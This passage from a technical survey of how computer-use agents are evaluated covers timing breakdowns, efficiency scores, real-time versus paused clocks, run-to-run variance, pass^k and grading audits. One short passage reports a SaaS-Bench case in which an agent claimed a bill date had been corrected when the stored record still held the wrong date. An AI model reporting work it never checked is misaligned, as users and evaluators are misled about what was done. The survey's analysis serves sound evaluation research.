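Someone waiting for an agent to fill in a form cares how long it takes, not how many steps it uses. Two agents can take the same number of steps and finish many minutes apart, and studies that time each part of an agent's work show why.

### Where the time goes

Every step takes time for a screenshot and a model call. Some agents then call a smaller model for grounding, turning a description such as "the blue Open button" into a screen position. The harness performs the action and waits for the page to load or respond. If the model returns something unusable, the harness may call it again. Requests can also queue, either at the model provider or on the evaluator's side while earlier runs finish.

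*cua-speedrun* timed the parts of a step that don't involve the model. In OSWorld's software, 2.52 seconds passed between the harness issuing a click and receiving the next screenshot. Of that, 2.00 seconds was a fixed pause to give the program time to react. Sending the click took 0.20 seconds, and the screenshot took 0.32.

Removing the pause made one agent slower. With a faster system that returned a screenshot within 0.03 seconds of a click, GPT-6 Astra's average time per task rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. The screenshots now arrived before programs had reacted. For example, after the agent opened a "Save As" window, the next screenshot didn't show it, and the agent asked for another 5.8 seconds later. The study repeated each setting five times, and the difference is nearly five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

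A reported duration also depends on when the timer runs. In *cua-speedrun*, it starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The measured time excludes preparing the desktop, grading the result and waiting for a free machine. It includes delays at the model provider, because they are part of the model call. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of when agents should look at the screen, subtracts the time spent in model calls. It also reports the share of time an agent loses by idling, looking too early or acting on an outdated view. These figures are more useful to someone improving a harness, who can't make the model faster.

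### Timing two agents from the inside

*OSWorld-Human*, published in June 2025, timed Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks with a 50-step limit. GPT-4.1 planned each action and then checked whether it had worked, a stage called reflection. At the start of a task, it also retrieved notes on similar tasks. Planning and reflection took 75 to 94% of the time, depending on the application. In the four Chrome tasks, they took 88%, while screenshots and actions together took about 3%.

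A later version of *OSWorld-Human* used 39 tasks and added a second agent, GTA1, with a limit of 100 steps. GTA1's planner, OpenAI's o3, proposes several actions in parallel at each step, and a judge picks one. This takes the place of a reflection stage.

| Average share of task time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection (S2) or judging (GTA1) | 33.6% | 22.5% |
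| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Retrieving notes | 3.1% | none |
| Screenshots | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Actions | 1.6% | 0.7% |

One task was to create a user account that could open only one folder. Agent S2 succeeded on its 50th and last step, after more than 40 minutes. GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as much time, because it makes four planning calls per step and retries any that fail to produce a valid action.

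Grounding is quick, but grounding errors can waste a lot of time. In 23% of GTA1's failures, the planner chose the right action but the grounding model gave the wrong position, so the agent kept repeating the step. It once spent 100 steps failing to open a folder. A better grounding model might have prevented that failure, which a faster planner would only have sped up.

Steps also became slower as a task went on, because the harness sent the whole history to the model each time. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If step times rise steadily from 10 to 30 seconds over 50 steps, the first 25 steps take about 6 minutes and the last 25 about 10. An agent that avoids unnecessary steps therefore saves more time than its step count suggests. Building an accessibility tree also delayed Agent S2, taking between 3 and 26 seconds.

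### Measuring agents against the shortest human path

Two computer science graduate students wrote a reference trajectory for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks to find out how many steps the tasks needed. Many tasks came from online questions, so the students could start from the published answers. They checked each other's work and performed the actions in OSWorld's virtual machine to confirm that the verifier accepted the result.

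Each trajectory has two step counts. In the single-action count, every click or key command is a step. The grouped count combines actions that need only one look at the screen, such as clicking a text field, typing and pressing Enter. In the June 2025 version, Chrome tasks averaged 6.8 single actions or 5.0 groups, and spreadsheet tasks averaged 13.6 single actions or 5.9 groups.

*OSWorld-Human* uses these counts in its Weighted Efficiency Score, which has one part for successes and one for failures:

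WES⁺ = (1/n) Σ r × h/a

WES⁻ = −(1/n) Σ (1 − r) × a/S

Here n is the number of tasks, r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, h is the human step count, a is the agent's step count and S is the agent's step limit. The paper prints sums without the 1/n, but the ranges it gives, 0 to 1 and −1 to 0, require averages. For example, an agent that takes 12 steps to solve a task that took a human 6 steps scores 0.5 towards WES⁺, and an agent that fails after 25 steps with a limit of 50 scores −0.5 towards WES⁻.

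The study scored 16 agents from their published trajectories. UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest success rate, 42.5%. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 solved 41.4% of the tasks but was more efficient, with a WES⁺ of 28.2% for single actions and 17.4% for grouped actions. On the tasks it solved, it took about 1.5 times as many steps as the students' single-action count and 2.4 times as many as their grouped count, calculated by dividing its success rate by each score. These ratios are harmonic means, which give little weight to very long runs, so the ordinary averages would be higher. The June 2025 version gives a range of 1.4 to 2.7 times for leading agents.

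The later version also shortened many of the human reference trajectories, reducing the average for VS Code from 6.3 single actions to 3.6. Shorter human paths should have lowered WES⁺, but each of the 16 agents has the same efficiency scores in both versions. The scores probably still use the older paths, so small differences between agents are not very reliable.

The formulas also have weaknesses. WES⁺ has no upper limit on a single task, unlike the SPL score used in navigation, so an agent that does ten clicks' worth of work with one piece of code could score far more than 1. WES⁻ rewards giving up early, and UI-TARS-72B-DPO had the best WES⁻ although it solved only 24.6% of the tasks. WES⁻ also uses each agent's own step limit, so an agent that fails after 50 steps loses a full point under a limit of 50 but half a point under a limit of 100. *OSWorld-Human* describes this as the fairest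 policy, but a common limit would make the scores easier to compare.

### How fast agents are now

The agents in that study are now more than a year old, and newer ones are much faster. *cua-speedrun* selected 50 OSWorld tasks to represent the full set and ran 56 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort on identical virtual machines. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds and 5.9 steps per task. Those 5.9 steps contained about 19 separate actions.

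That is roughly the speed of the people who tested the original benchmark, whose median time was 112 seconds according to *OS-Omni*. The comparison is loose because the figures cover different sets of tasks, and one is a mean while the other is a median. On a selection of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, GPT-6 Astra at high effort averaged about 15 minutes and earned 75.0% partial credit. A skilled person would probably take much longer, given the estimated median of 1.6 hours for the full set, but the agent often left work unfinished.

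Agents were still slower than people on very short tasks in *ComponentBench*, which tests individual parts of web pages. The fastest configuration, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered boxes on its screenshots, took 3.7 times as long as people, and the slowest, GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots, took 21.5 times as long. Agents that used numbered boxes or an accessibility tree took a median of exactly as many steps as people, but each step took longer. A delay of a few seconds per step matters little in a 15-minute task, but it can be longer than the time a person needs to tick a box.

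### Three ways to run the clock

Evaluators can let the page keep running while the model computes its next action, pause the page, or limit only the number of steps. Limiting only steps works best on pages that don't change by themselves.

*Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in Minecraft worlds that keep running while the model thinks. Agents walk through copies of 30 real places, such as Buckingham Palace, and must visit up to 12 stops in order. The verifier checks the player's position once a second throughout. An agent can start walking, ask for a new picture two seconds later and stop if there is a wall ahead. Each task has a limit of 500 steps and six hours.

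The six-hour limit puts little pressure on the agent. It allows an average of 43 seconds for each of the 500 steps, so an agent that averages less than that reaches the step limit first. The game also has no monsters and it is always noon, so standing still to think is usually safe. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 35.0% at low reasoning effort to 50.6% at maximum effort, even though it wrote 3.4 times as much. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, 85.6%, and averaged only 106 turns.

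*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) instead pauses games while the model thinks. Its agents try out websites and games that coding models have built, and a judge uses the recordings to decide which of two versions people would prefer. A script controls each game's timers and animations. An ordinary action moves the game forward by half a second, while holding a key or waiting moves it forward by the requested time. The limit is 30 steps, or about 15 seconds of play if every action is ordinary. Other web apps run in real time.

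Pausing suits this purpose because the aim is to test whether the game works, not how quickly the agent reacts. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, adding the recordings raised agreement with people's preferences from 65.6% to 69.1%. Chi and colleagues didn't test how much of that gain depended on pausing.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with the clock running and with it paused. The benchmark has 30 web tasks and 20 games in which lateness matters, such as winning an auction before bidding closes. Its "token clock" moves the page forward one second for every 64 tokens the model writes, regardless of server speed, so a model that writes 320 tokens acts five seconds later.

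| Model at low reasoning effort | Seconds per decision | Clock running | Token clock | Clock paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 1.6 | 15.3% | 22% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.7 | 27.3% | 54% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 3.3 | 13.3% | 2% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7 | 15.3% | 44% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 18.0% | 34% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.0 | 13.3% | 24% | 60% |

Claude Opus 5 and the much faster GPT-Realtime-2 tied at 15.3% with the clock running, but Opus 5 led by 62% to 16% with the clock paused. Opus 5 is far better at deciding what to do, but on these tasks it loses that advantage when the clock is running because it decides too late. The 46-point gap is much too large to be chance on 50 tasks. GPT-Realtime-2 scored higher on the token clock than on the paused clock, but that difference is probably chance, since pausing gives it more time.

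More reasoning helped all six models when the clock was paused. It raised Opus 5's score from 62% to 70% in that condition, but lowered it from 44% to 30% on the token clock. In *Mine Odyssey*, more reasoning helped the same model while the clock was running. The results probably differ mainly because of how quickly a delay leads to failure, so knowing that an environment runs in real time isn't enough to tell how much speed matters.

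A slow, accurate model benefits most when a test limits only steps. In *cua-speedrun*, Kimi K3 at maximum effort scored 89.6% on the OSWorld tasks with an average of 11.7 steps, while GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort scored 61.8% with almost as many steps, 10.1. But Kimi K3 took about 440 seconds per task and Luna took 74, so Luna would probably have scored higher under a two-minute limit.

A running clock is the right choice if the real task has a deadline, and a paused clock is better for studying the quality of decisions. For ordinary pages that wait for the user, a step limit with a generous time limit is usually enough if the evaluator publishes the durations. LongPuzzleBench set a tighter limit of one hour, including thinking time, which affected scores. The token clock is easier to reproduce than real time, but a model that really is faster gains no advantage under it. It also depends on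 providers to report hidden reasoning tokens accurately, and Tang and colleagues had to leave out two models because no token counts were available for them.

### Why durations are hard to reproduce

The computer running the website or desktop can affect success as well as speed. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, described "seemingly absurd situations where machine performance correlates with evaluation results". A likely cause is the fixed pause after each action. On a slow machine, a program may still be loading when the pause ends, so the agent acts on an outdated screenshot. The lab adjusted the pauses for different types of cloud machine. It also found that the office suite LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time on a new machine. The lab did not report how much these problems changed scores.

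Running many tests in parallel can slow each one. The lab's earlier setup ran 8 or even 16 desktops on one server, so they had to share its processor and memory. Moving to separate cloud machines cut the time for a full evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes.

Region matters mostly because websites can restrict access. Some sites blocked the lab's machines, and NBA.com restricted access by location. When *cua-speedrun* placed the agent and its desktop in New York, communication between them added only about 5 milliseconds per action. The distance to the model provider's servers could matter more, but the study doesn't measure its effect separately.

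Provider load is harder to control. *cua-speedrun* warns that its times reflect conditions on the day of each test, and that providers can later change a model's speed or price. Its five repeats of GPT-6 Astra at low effort varied by 2.2 seconds around an average of 89.5 seconds, so a careful evaluator can get stable times within one setup. Those repeats don't show how much the time would change on another provider. An open-weight model's speed also depends on the hardware each user chooses to run it on.

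Reasoning effort is easy to report, but its effect on time and score is hard to predict. Raising Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium effort increased its time on the OSWorld tasks from 127 to 250 seconds and left its score at 91.6%. For the older Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the same change cut the time from 492 to 268 seconds and raised the score from 33.6% to 57.6%. At low effort, the older model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations. It wrote fewer tokens than at medium effort but made 56 model calls per task instead of 33.

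The harness can also affect how long a task takes. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort took 74 seconds per task when the evaluators called it directly and 145 seconds inside Codex, though it also scored higher in Codex. At medium effort, it was slower and less accurate inside Codex. Limiting GPT-6 Astra to one action per response at its extra-high setting raised its time from 127 to 183 seconds without changing its score. A published duration is therefore very hard to interpret if only the model is named.

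### Time, tokens and money

Token counts and cost are alternatives to duration because they don't depend on how busy a server is. But the measures often give different results. Four configurations in *cua-speedrun* all scored 91.6% on the 50 OSWorld tasks.

| Configuration | Seconds per task | Cost per task | Tokens written | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 127 | $0.71 | 2,060 | 7.1 |
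| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 127 | $0.11 | 1,564 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 136 | $0.66 | 3,735 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort | 250 | $0.22 | 5,365 | 27.2 |

GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps but cost the most. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort took more than twice as many steps but was just as fast, for less than a sixth of the price. At medium effort, it was the slowest of the four but cost a third as much as Opus 5.

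Token counts are useful for comparing settings of one model, but they are a poor guide to cost across models. In *Mine Odyssey*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote 618,000 tokens per task and cost $1.11, while Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort wrote 250,000 and cost $19.21. Even for one model, the measures can grow at different rates. Between low and maximum effort, Opus 5's turns rose by 11%, its cost by 83% and its written tokens by 241%.

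Counting only the tokens a model writes also leaves out the prompts it reads, which accounted for about two-thirds of GTA1's planning cost in the later *OSWorld-Human* study. The study reports an average of $2.43 per task, but at its listed prices, its token totals come to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or $7.87 each. Readers can find this discrepancy because the study published its token totals, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any dollar figure.

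The number of model calls doesn't predict duration either. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a system that checks an agent's work as it goes. Over 36 attempts, TaskVM made fewer model calls than an ordinary agent (1,126 versus 1,361) but took more than twice as long (19,960 seconds versus 9,010), because checking results and updating its record of the task also took time.

Duration is useful to someone who waits for results, and cost is useful to someone who runs thousands of tasks overnight. The number of tokens read and written is better for a researcher who wants to repeat a result next year, because prices and server speeds don't affect it. Averages of all three measures also depend on whether they include failed and censored runs. *cua-speedrun* includes failures in its average times, while *ComponentBench* gives its slowest agent's average time for successful tasks only.

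### People as a yardstick

Human times and step counts help evaluators judge how difficult a task is, set limits and describe an agent's speed in familiar terms. But the two measures can rank tasks differently. In *OS-Omni*, people took an average of 89 steps and 165 seconds for tasks on macOS, and 46 steps and 207 seconds on Android, so the macOS tasks took about twice as many steps but less time. *OS-Omni* also reports that its tasks take 1.8 times as long as OSWorld's, but this compares its average with OSWorld's median. A few slow attempts can raise an average a lot, so the true ratio may be smaller.

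A task that is quick for a person can still be hard for an agent. *OSWORLD 2.0* grouped its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. Of the tasks that take a person over two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take under 30 minutes. Only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for agents. Some short tasks need careful looking or precise interaction, which people barely notice doing. A time limit of, say, three times the human time would therefore be generous for some tasks and far too short for others.

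Preparation also changes the human result. The original OSWorld testers solved 72.36% of the tasks. The students who built *OSWorld-Human* could consult published answers and correct their work, and they produced an accepted solution for every task. Agents that score 90% have therefore beaten the first group but not the second. *cua-speedrun* uses the first group's score when it says that agents have surpassed human performance on OSWorld.

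*Realtime-Bench* shows most clearly how a human comparison can mislead. Tang and colleagues recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task. On the web tasks, people succeeded in 7.3% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra at high effort in 52.2%. In the games, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts and the best agent in 31.7%. Averaged over all 50 tasks, people scored about 33% and GPT-6 Astra about 43%, which hides people's large lead in the games.

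People and agents worked under different conditions. People could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the clock started. They saw the page move continuously, while most agents received one picture per second, along with labels for everything they could click. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 to 11.1 seconds for agents. Tang and colleagues attribute the agents' lead on web tasks to their domain knowledge and quick understanding of detailed instructions. That is plausible, since the pages had unfamiliar rules, but the labels may have helped too. Letting people practise on similar pages first would show how much of the 45-point gap comes from unfamiliarity, and testing the agents without labels would show how much comes from the interface.

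## Studies that repeat the same test

Repeated runs of an agent differ in outcome as well as duration. An agent may complete a task once and fail it an hour later with the same model, harness and limits, so a score from a single run depends partly on luck. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this variation by running the same tests up to 20 times.

### How identical attempts come to differ

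A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely token. Its output can still vary even then, because servers process many requests together and the grouping slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. Server load can therefore affect an agent's actions as well as its speed.

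*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-32B attempted the same programming task twice at temperature zero. The two attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one, the model then planned to search for a particular piece of code, searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to look through the project's source, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

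A browser adds more sources of variation. A page may still be loading when the harness takes a screenshot, and a live site may show different stock or a new pop-up. Xie and colleagues warn that a changed network address or a limit on requests can stop OSWorld's Google Drive tasks from starting. They also provide a proxy option for users whose agents score lower because websites flag them as bots.

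### How much scores vary between runs

Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results gives the number of runs behind each score. These are some of the entries with more than one.

| Agent | Step limit | Runs | Average score | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 2 | 80.4% | 2.2 |
| Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 5 | 66.0% | 1.1 |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5 | 100 | 10 | 62.6% | 1.5 |
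| Agentic-Lybic-Maestro | 50 | 2 | 56.9% | 0.2 |
| OpenCUA-72B (preview) | 100 | 3 | 45.0% | 0.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 2 | 27.4% | 2.2 |

The ten runs of Agent S3 are the best evidence of how much scores vary between runs, since two runs give only a rough estimate. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than two points about a third of the time.

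Most entries have only one run, so their variation between runs is unknown, even though the table lists their standard deviation as 0.0. Of the ten highest-ranked entries, only Holo3 has a second run. It ranks eighth by its average, but its better run alone would have put it sixth.

Coding agents' scores vary by similar amounts. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, running each ten times on 500 programming tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable, and it cut one model's average from 31.4% to 20.4%.

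Total scores hide much of the variation between runs, because an unexpected success on one task offsets an unexpected failure on another. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.2 solved 44 of 507 business tasks in all 20 attempts and 77 in none. It solved the other 386, about three-quarters of the benchmark, in some attempts but not others. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of its combinations of agent setup and task finished in some runs but not in others. When the analysis included runs that did not meet a set requirement, differences between setups explained only 39.4% of the variation in scores. By a standard formula, averaging five runs would raise that share to about 76%.

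Browser agents show the same instability on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 tasks in real business software, such as approving an expense claim and then recording the payment in another program. For four models, taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial-credit score by about 8 points. The top three models in the main results were within a point of each other, which is too close to rank them reliably.

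### Too few runs or too few tasks

A score can be uncertain because the agent is inconsistent or because the benchmark has few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. Suppose an agent attempts each of M tasks N times, and its chance of success on a task is ρ. The variance of its average score, as an estimate for the wider set of tasks from which the M were drawn, is

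Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of ρ from task to task and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average randomness of a single attempt. More attempts shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

Agent S3's published figures are enough to estimate both terms, if chance affects each task independently. A spread of 1.5 points over 361 tasks implies an average ρ(1 − ρ) of about 0.08, which leaves about 0.15 for τ². Run-to-run variation therefore accounts for about a third of the variance of a single run's score, compared with two-thirds in Miller's worked example, where difficulty is evenly distributed. The share is smaller for Agent S3 because it has more tasks that it nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

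Ten runs reduce the standard error of Agent S3's score on these 361 tasks from 1.5 points to 0.5. When the score is used to estimate performance on new tasks of the same kind, its standard error falls only from about 2.5 points to 2.1, and no number of runs would bring it below 2. Milletarì and Kundu add that extra runs can't correct for unrepresentative tasks in a benchmark.

### Experiments on the causes

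In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested several possible causes of inconsistency on OSWorld by running each task three times per condition. They compared the average success rate with pass^3, the share of tasks that an agent solved all three times.

They first removed the model's own randomness by setting the temperature to zero and using software that keeps the grouping of requests from affecting the output. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a small Qwen model. For all three, pass^3 remained 8 to 13 points below the average success rate. Without that randomness, a model's runs can diverge only if its input differs, so small differences in what the agents saw on screen probably caused the remaining inconsistency.

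The next test changed the desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icons and time zone, none of which should have affected the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed. Evaluators who want comparable runs should therefore reset the screen's appearance as well as the files.

Clearer instructions had a larger effect. One task's instruction is "Make Times New Roman the default Font", which could mean the default for the open document or for the whole program, and the grader accepts only the second. Rewriting such instructions raised GPT-5's average success rate from 57.6% to 68.1%, Claude's from 70.2% to 73.1% and Kimi's from 50.8% to 55.5%. But the rewriting drew on the grading code, so part of the gain may come from the agents knowing what the grader checks.

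Ambiguity also seems to explain failure better than it explains inconsistency. With the clearer instructions, the gap between average success and pass^3 narrowed from 12.2 to 10.5 points for GPT-5 and from 9.0 to 5.8 for Claude. For Kimi, which succeeded more often but not much more consistently, the gap widened from 15.1 to 17.3.

### Choosing the best of ten attempts

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, introduced Agent S3, which simplifies the planning of the earlier Agent S2 and can also write code. Because its results vary between runs, they raised its score by adding a system that picks one of ten attempts at each task. With GPT-5, Agent S3 averages 62.6% over ten runs, and the added system raises this to 69.9%.

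The ten attempts run in separate virtual machines from the same starting state. For each action, a model compares screenshots taken before and three seconds after, and writes down what changed. For clicks, the model also gets a marker at the pointer's position and an enlarged view of that spot. GPT-5 then reads all ten accounts, along with the first and last screenshots of each attempt, and picks one. It isn't given the verifier's results, and only the chosen attempt counts towards the score.

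The choice mattered on 159 of the 361 tasks, where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. The judge picked a successful attempt on 78.4% of these tasks. The published averages imply that a random pick would have succeeded on about 62%. In one case the judge relied on an account that recorded a setting of −17 as 17. It also tended to pick attempts with many visible actions over ones that finished the job in a single piece of code.

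Comparing ten attempts by the smaller GPT-5 Mini side by side raised the score to 60.2%, from an average of 49.8% for single attempts. A judge that rated each attempt separately and picked the highest-rated one reached only 50.4%.

Agent S3's 69.9% is its success rate when a judge selects one of ten attempts at each task. It differs from pass@1, which allows only one attempt, and from pass@10, because the judge can select a failed attempt when another succeeded. The later reliability study reports a pass@10 of about 78% for this agent, so the judge's selections achieved a little under half of the possible gain over pass@1.

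If the rules allow a system made up of ten agents and a judge, it is reasonable to call 69.9% that system's pass@1. But the system may use 1,000 steps per task, ten times the listed limit of 100. Ten attempts also cost about $7.20 per task, compared with $0.72 for one, before paying for the judge. Yutori's table marks such entries as "multi-rollout", and they are comparable only with systems given a similar total budget.

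### From pass@k to pass^k

Yao and colleagues devised pass^k in 2024 for customer-service agents, which need to handle the same request correctly every time. Researchers have since used it to evaluate computer-use and coding agents. For Agent S3 with GPT-5, pass^10 is about 36%, less than half its pass@10.

Pass^k can also rank agents differently from pass@1. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, at 58.3%, but second on pass^20, at 46.9%. Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%, so it is a good choice only if someone can check its work and try again. The pass^20 figures come from the biased formula and are somewhat too high. For GPT-5.2, the formula gives 11.8%, but the model solved only 44 tasks, or 8.7%, in all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on pass^20 is therefore weak evidence that it is more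 reliable.

A study that reports only pass@k leaves out the first-try success rate, which is what most users would experience. Huang and colleagues, for example, show that GPT-5.4 can pass 82% of browser-game levels within 20 attempts, but not how many it passes on the first.

### One attempt per task and one run of the benchmark

"One attempt per task" is a rule about what counts as success, and it doesn't limit how much data an evaluator can collect. An evaluator can follow the rule and still run the benchmark ten times, as long as each attempt starts from a reset state and every attempt counts in the average. Agent S3's 62.6% is a pass@1 score estimated this way.

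Attempts are not comparable if the agent carries something over from one to the next. In another experiment in the reliability study, agents received advice drawn from their earlier attempts at the same task. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. This is a useful result about learning, but a third-round score does not measure first-attempt performance.

Publishing only the best run also breaks the rule, even if each task had one attempt in that run. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would on average score about 2.3 points above the agent's true level. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less deliberate error, in which one setup led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. The three decimal places made this lead look far more precise than it was, since a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300 and nobody had repeated the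 runs.

### Retries within an episode

Under a one-attempt rule, an agent may still correct its own mistakes, because noticing and fixing errors is part of doing the task well. It can click again, reload a page or undo a change, as long as these actions count toward its step and time limits and nobody tells it whether the task is done.

Agents often try to correct an error without checking that the correction was saved. In one SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 created a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the error at step 124 and opened the form to fix it, but never checked that the change had been saved. At step 210 it reported the date as 20 March, although the stored bill was still dated 19 March.

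A retry prompted by the verifier is different, because it gives the agent information it wouldn't have in normal use. The reliability study told agents when they had failed and allowed up to five retries. The average success rate rose from 57.6% to 64.5% for GPT-5, from 70.2% to 73.2% for Claude and from 50.8% to 62.3% for Kimi. When a simulated user also explained what was wrong, Kimi reached 72.7%, almost level with GPT-5 at 73.0%. A benchmark that allows such retries should report their results separately, since they can make two agents' success rates almost equal.

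GTA1 chooses among several proposed actions at each step, but the page receives a single sequence of actions, so this still counts as one attempt. Yutori's table accordingly doesn't mark GTA1 as multi-rollout.

If the browser crashes for reasons unrelated to the agent, it is fair to run the task again, but the evaluator should decide in advance which faults justify a rerun. Otherwise, the evaluator may look for faults only in the runs that failed.

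### How many runs a comparison needs

Bjarnason and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs per agent, n, needed to detect a gap of Δ points:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 means that the test will detect a real gap of that size 80% of the time. With σ at 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs to detect a gap of 2 points, two runs for a gap of 5 points and 36 for a gap of 1 point.

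Smaller benchmarks need more runs because σ grows as the number of tasks falls. The table scales Agent S3's 1.5 points to smaller sets of similar tasks.

| Tasks in the benchmark | Standard deviation between runs | Runs per agent for a 2-point gap | Runs per agent for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 361 | 1.5 points | 9 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.85 points | 32 | 6 |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 64 | 11 |

At Agent S3's prices, one run of OSWorld costs about $260. Testing for a 5-point gap between two agents takes two runs of each, or about $1,000, which most research groups can afford. Testing for a 2-point gap takes nine runs of each, or about $4,700, which is often not worth the expense.

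These numbers apply only to a gap on the benchmark's own tasks. A 2-point lead that holds across nine runs could still disappear on a different set of 361 tasks, so adding tasks is usually better than adding runs. Repeated runs are better when new tasks take a lot of work to write, or when the evaluator wants to measure consistency itself.

### When one attempt is the right rule

Scoring one attempt is right when the real task allows only one, such as making a payment that can't be reversed or logging in to a website that locks users out after a few failures. Selecting from ten attempts is impossible then, unless they can first be run in copies of the environment. The Agent S3 paper notes that attempts on separate virtual machines can still interfere with each other if they share an email account or a shopping cart.

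Cost is another reason. If a task takes an agent an hour and costs $20, few users will pay for ten attempts, so a score that assumes ten attempts is of little use to them.

The rule is misleading when retrying takes little effort and someone can check the result. An agent that finds a file in 60% of attempts is quite useful if the user can see at once whether it is the right file. One attempt is also weak evidence of what an agent can do. Agent S3, for example, failed some tasks in most runs but solved them in others. For a general comparison of browser agents, the best practice is to score single attempts, repeat the whole benchmark at least three times, and publish the result of every attempt so that readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k.

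## Audits of scored runs

Researchers look for grading mistakes by reviewing the screenshots and actions from finished runs and judging for themselves whether the agent did the task. Repeating a benchmark averages out the agent's luck, but it doesn't correct these mistakes. For example, a grading program that accepts only one wording of a correct answer will reject other correct wordings in every run.

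### Correct work that verifiers rejected

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 public runs from five benchmarks that had been scored as failures, and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was broken and no agent could have passed.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct result rejected | Broken task |
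|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five recommended books, but the verifier marked the run as failed. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) from another.

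The 15.3% figure has a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. Two models labelled every run, and two groups of people labelled 104 of them, including all those on which the models differed. On those 104 runs, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on who was labelling. Without screenshots, one model found 8 rejected successes instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. Runs published for others to check should therefore include the screenshots.

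### What the errors do to a score

If an agent scores 60% and 10.7% of its recorded failures were really successes, its true score is 60 + 0.107 × 40 = 64.3%. For an agent that scores 90%, the same correction gives 90 + 0.107 × 10 = 91.1%. Both results assume that the share of failures that are misscored is the same for weak and strong agents, and that every recorded success is correct.

The first assumption is doubtful because a better agent produces more correct results for the verifier to wrongly reject. If the verifier instead rejects a fixed share of correct results, the agent that truly solved 64.3% of tasks but scored 60% lost 6.7% of its successes. If the agent that scored 90% lost the same share, its true score would be 96.4%, and verifier errors would account for nearly two-thirds of its recorded failures. On browser benchmarks where the best agents now score above 90%, the last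 few points may therefore depend more on the verifier than on the agent.

Auditing only the runs scored as failures can't test the second assumption. Such an audit can find successes that the verifier missed, but not failures that the verifier accepted.

### Checking both kinds of verdict

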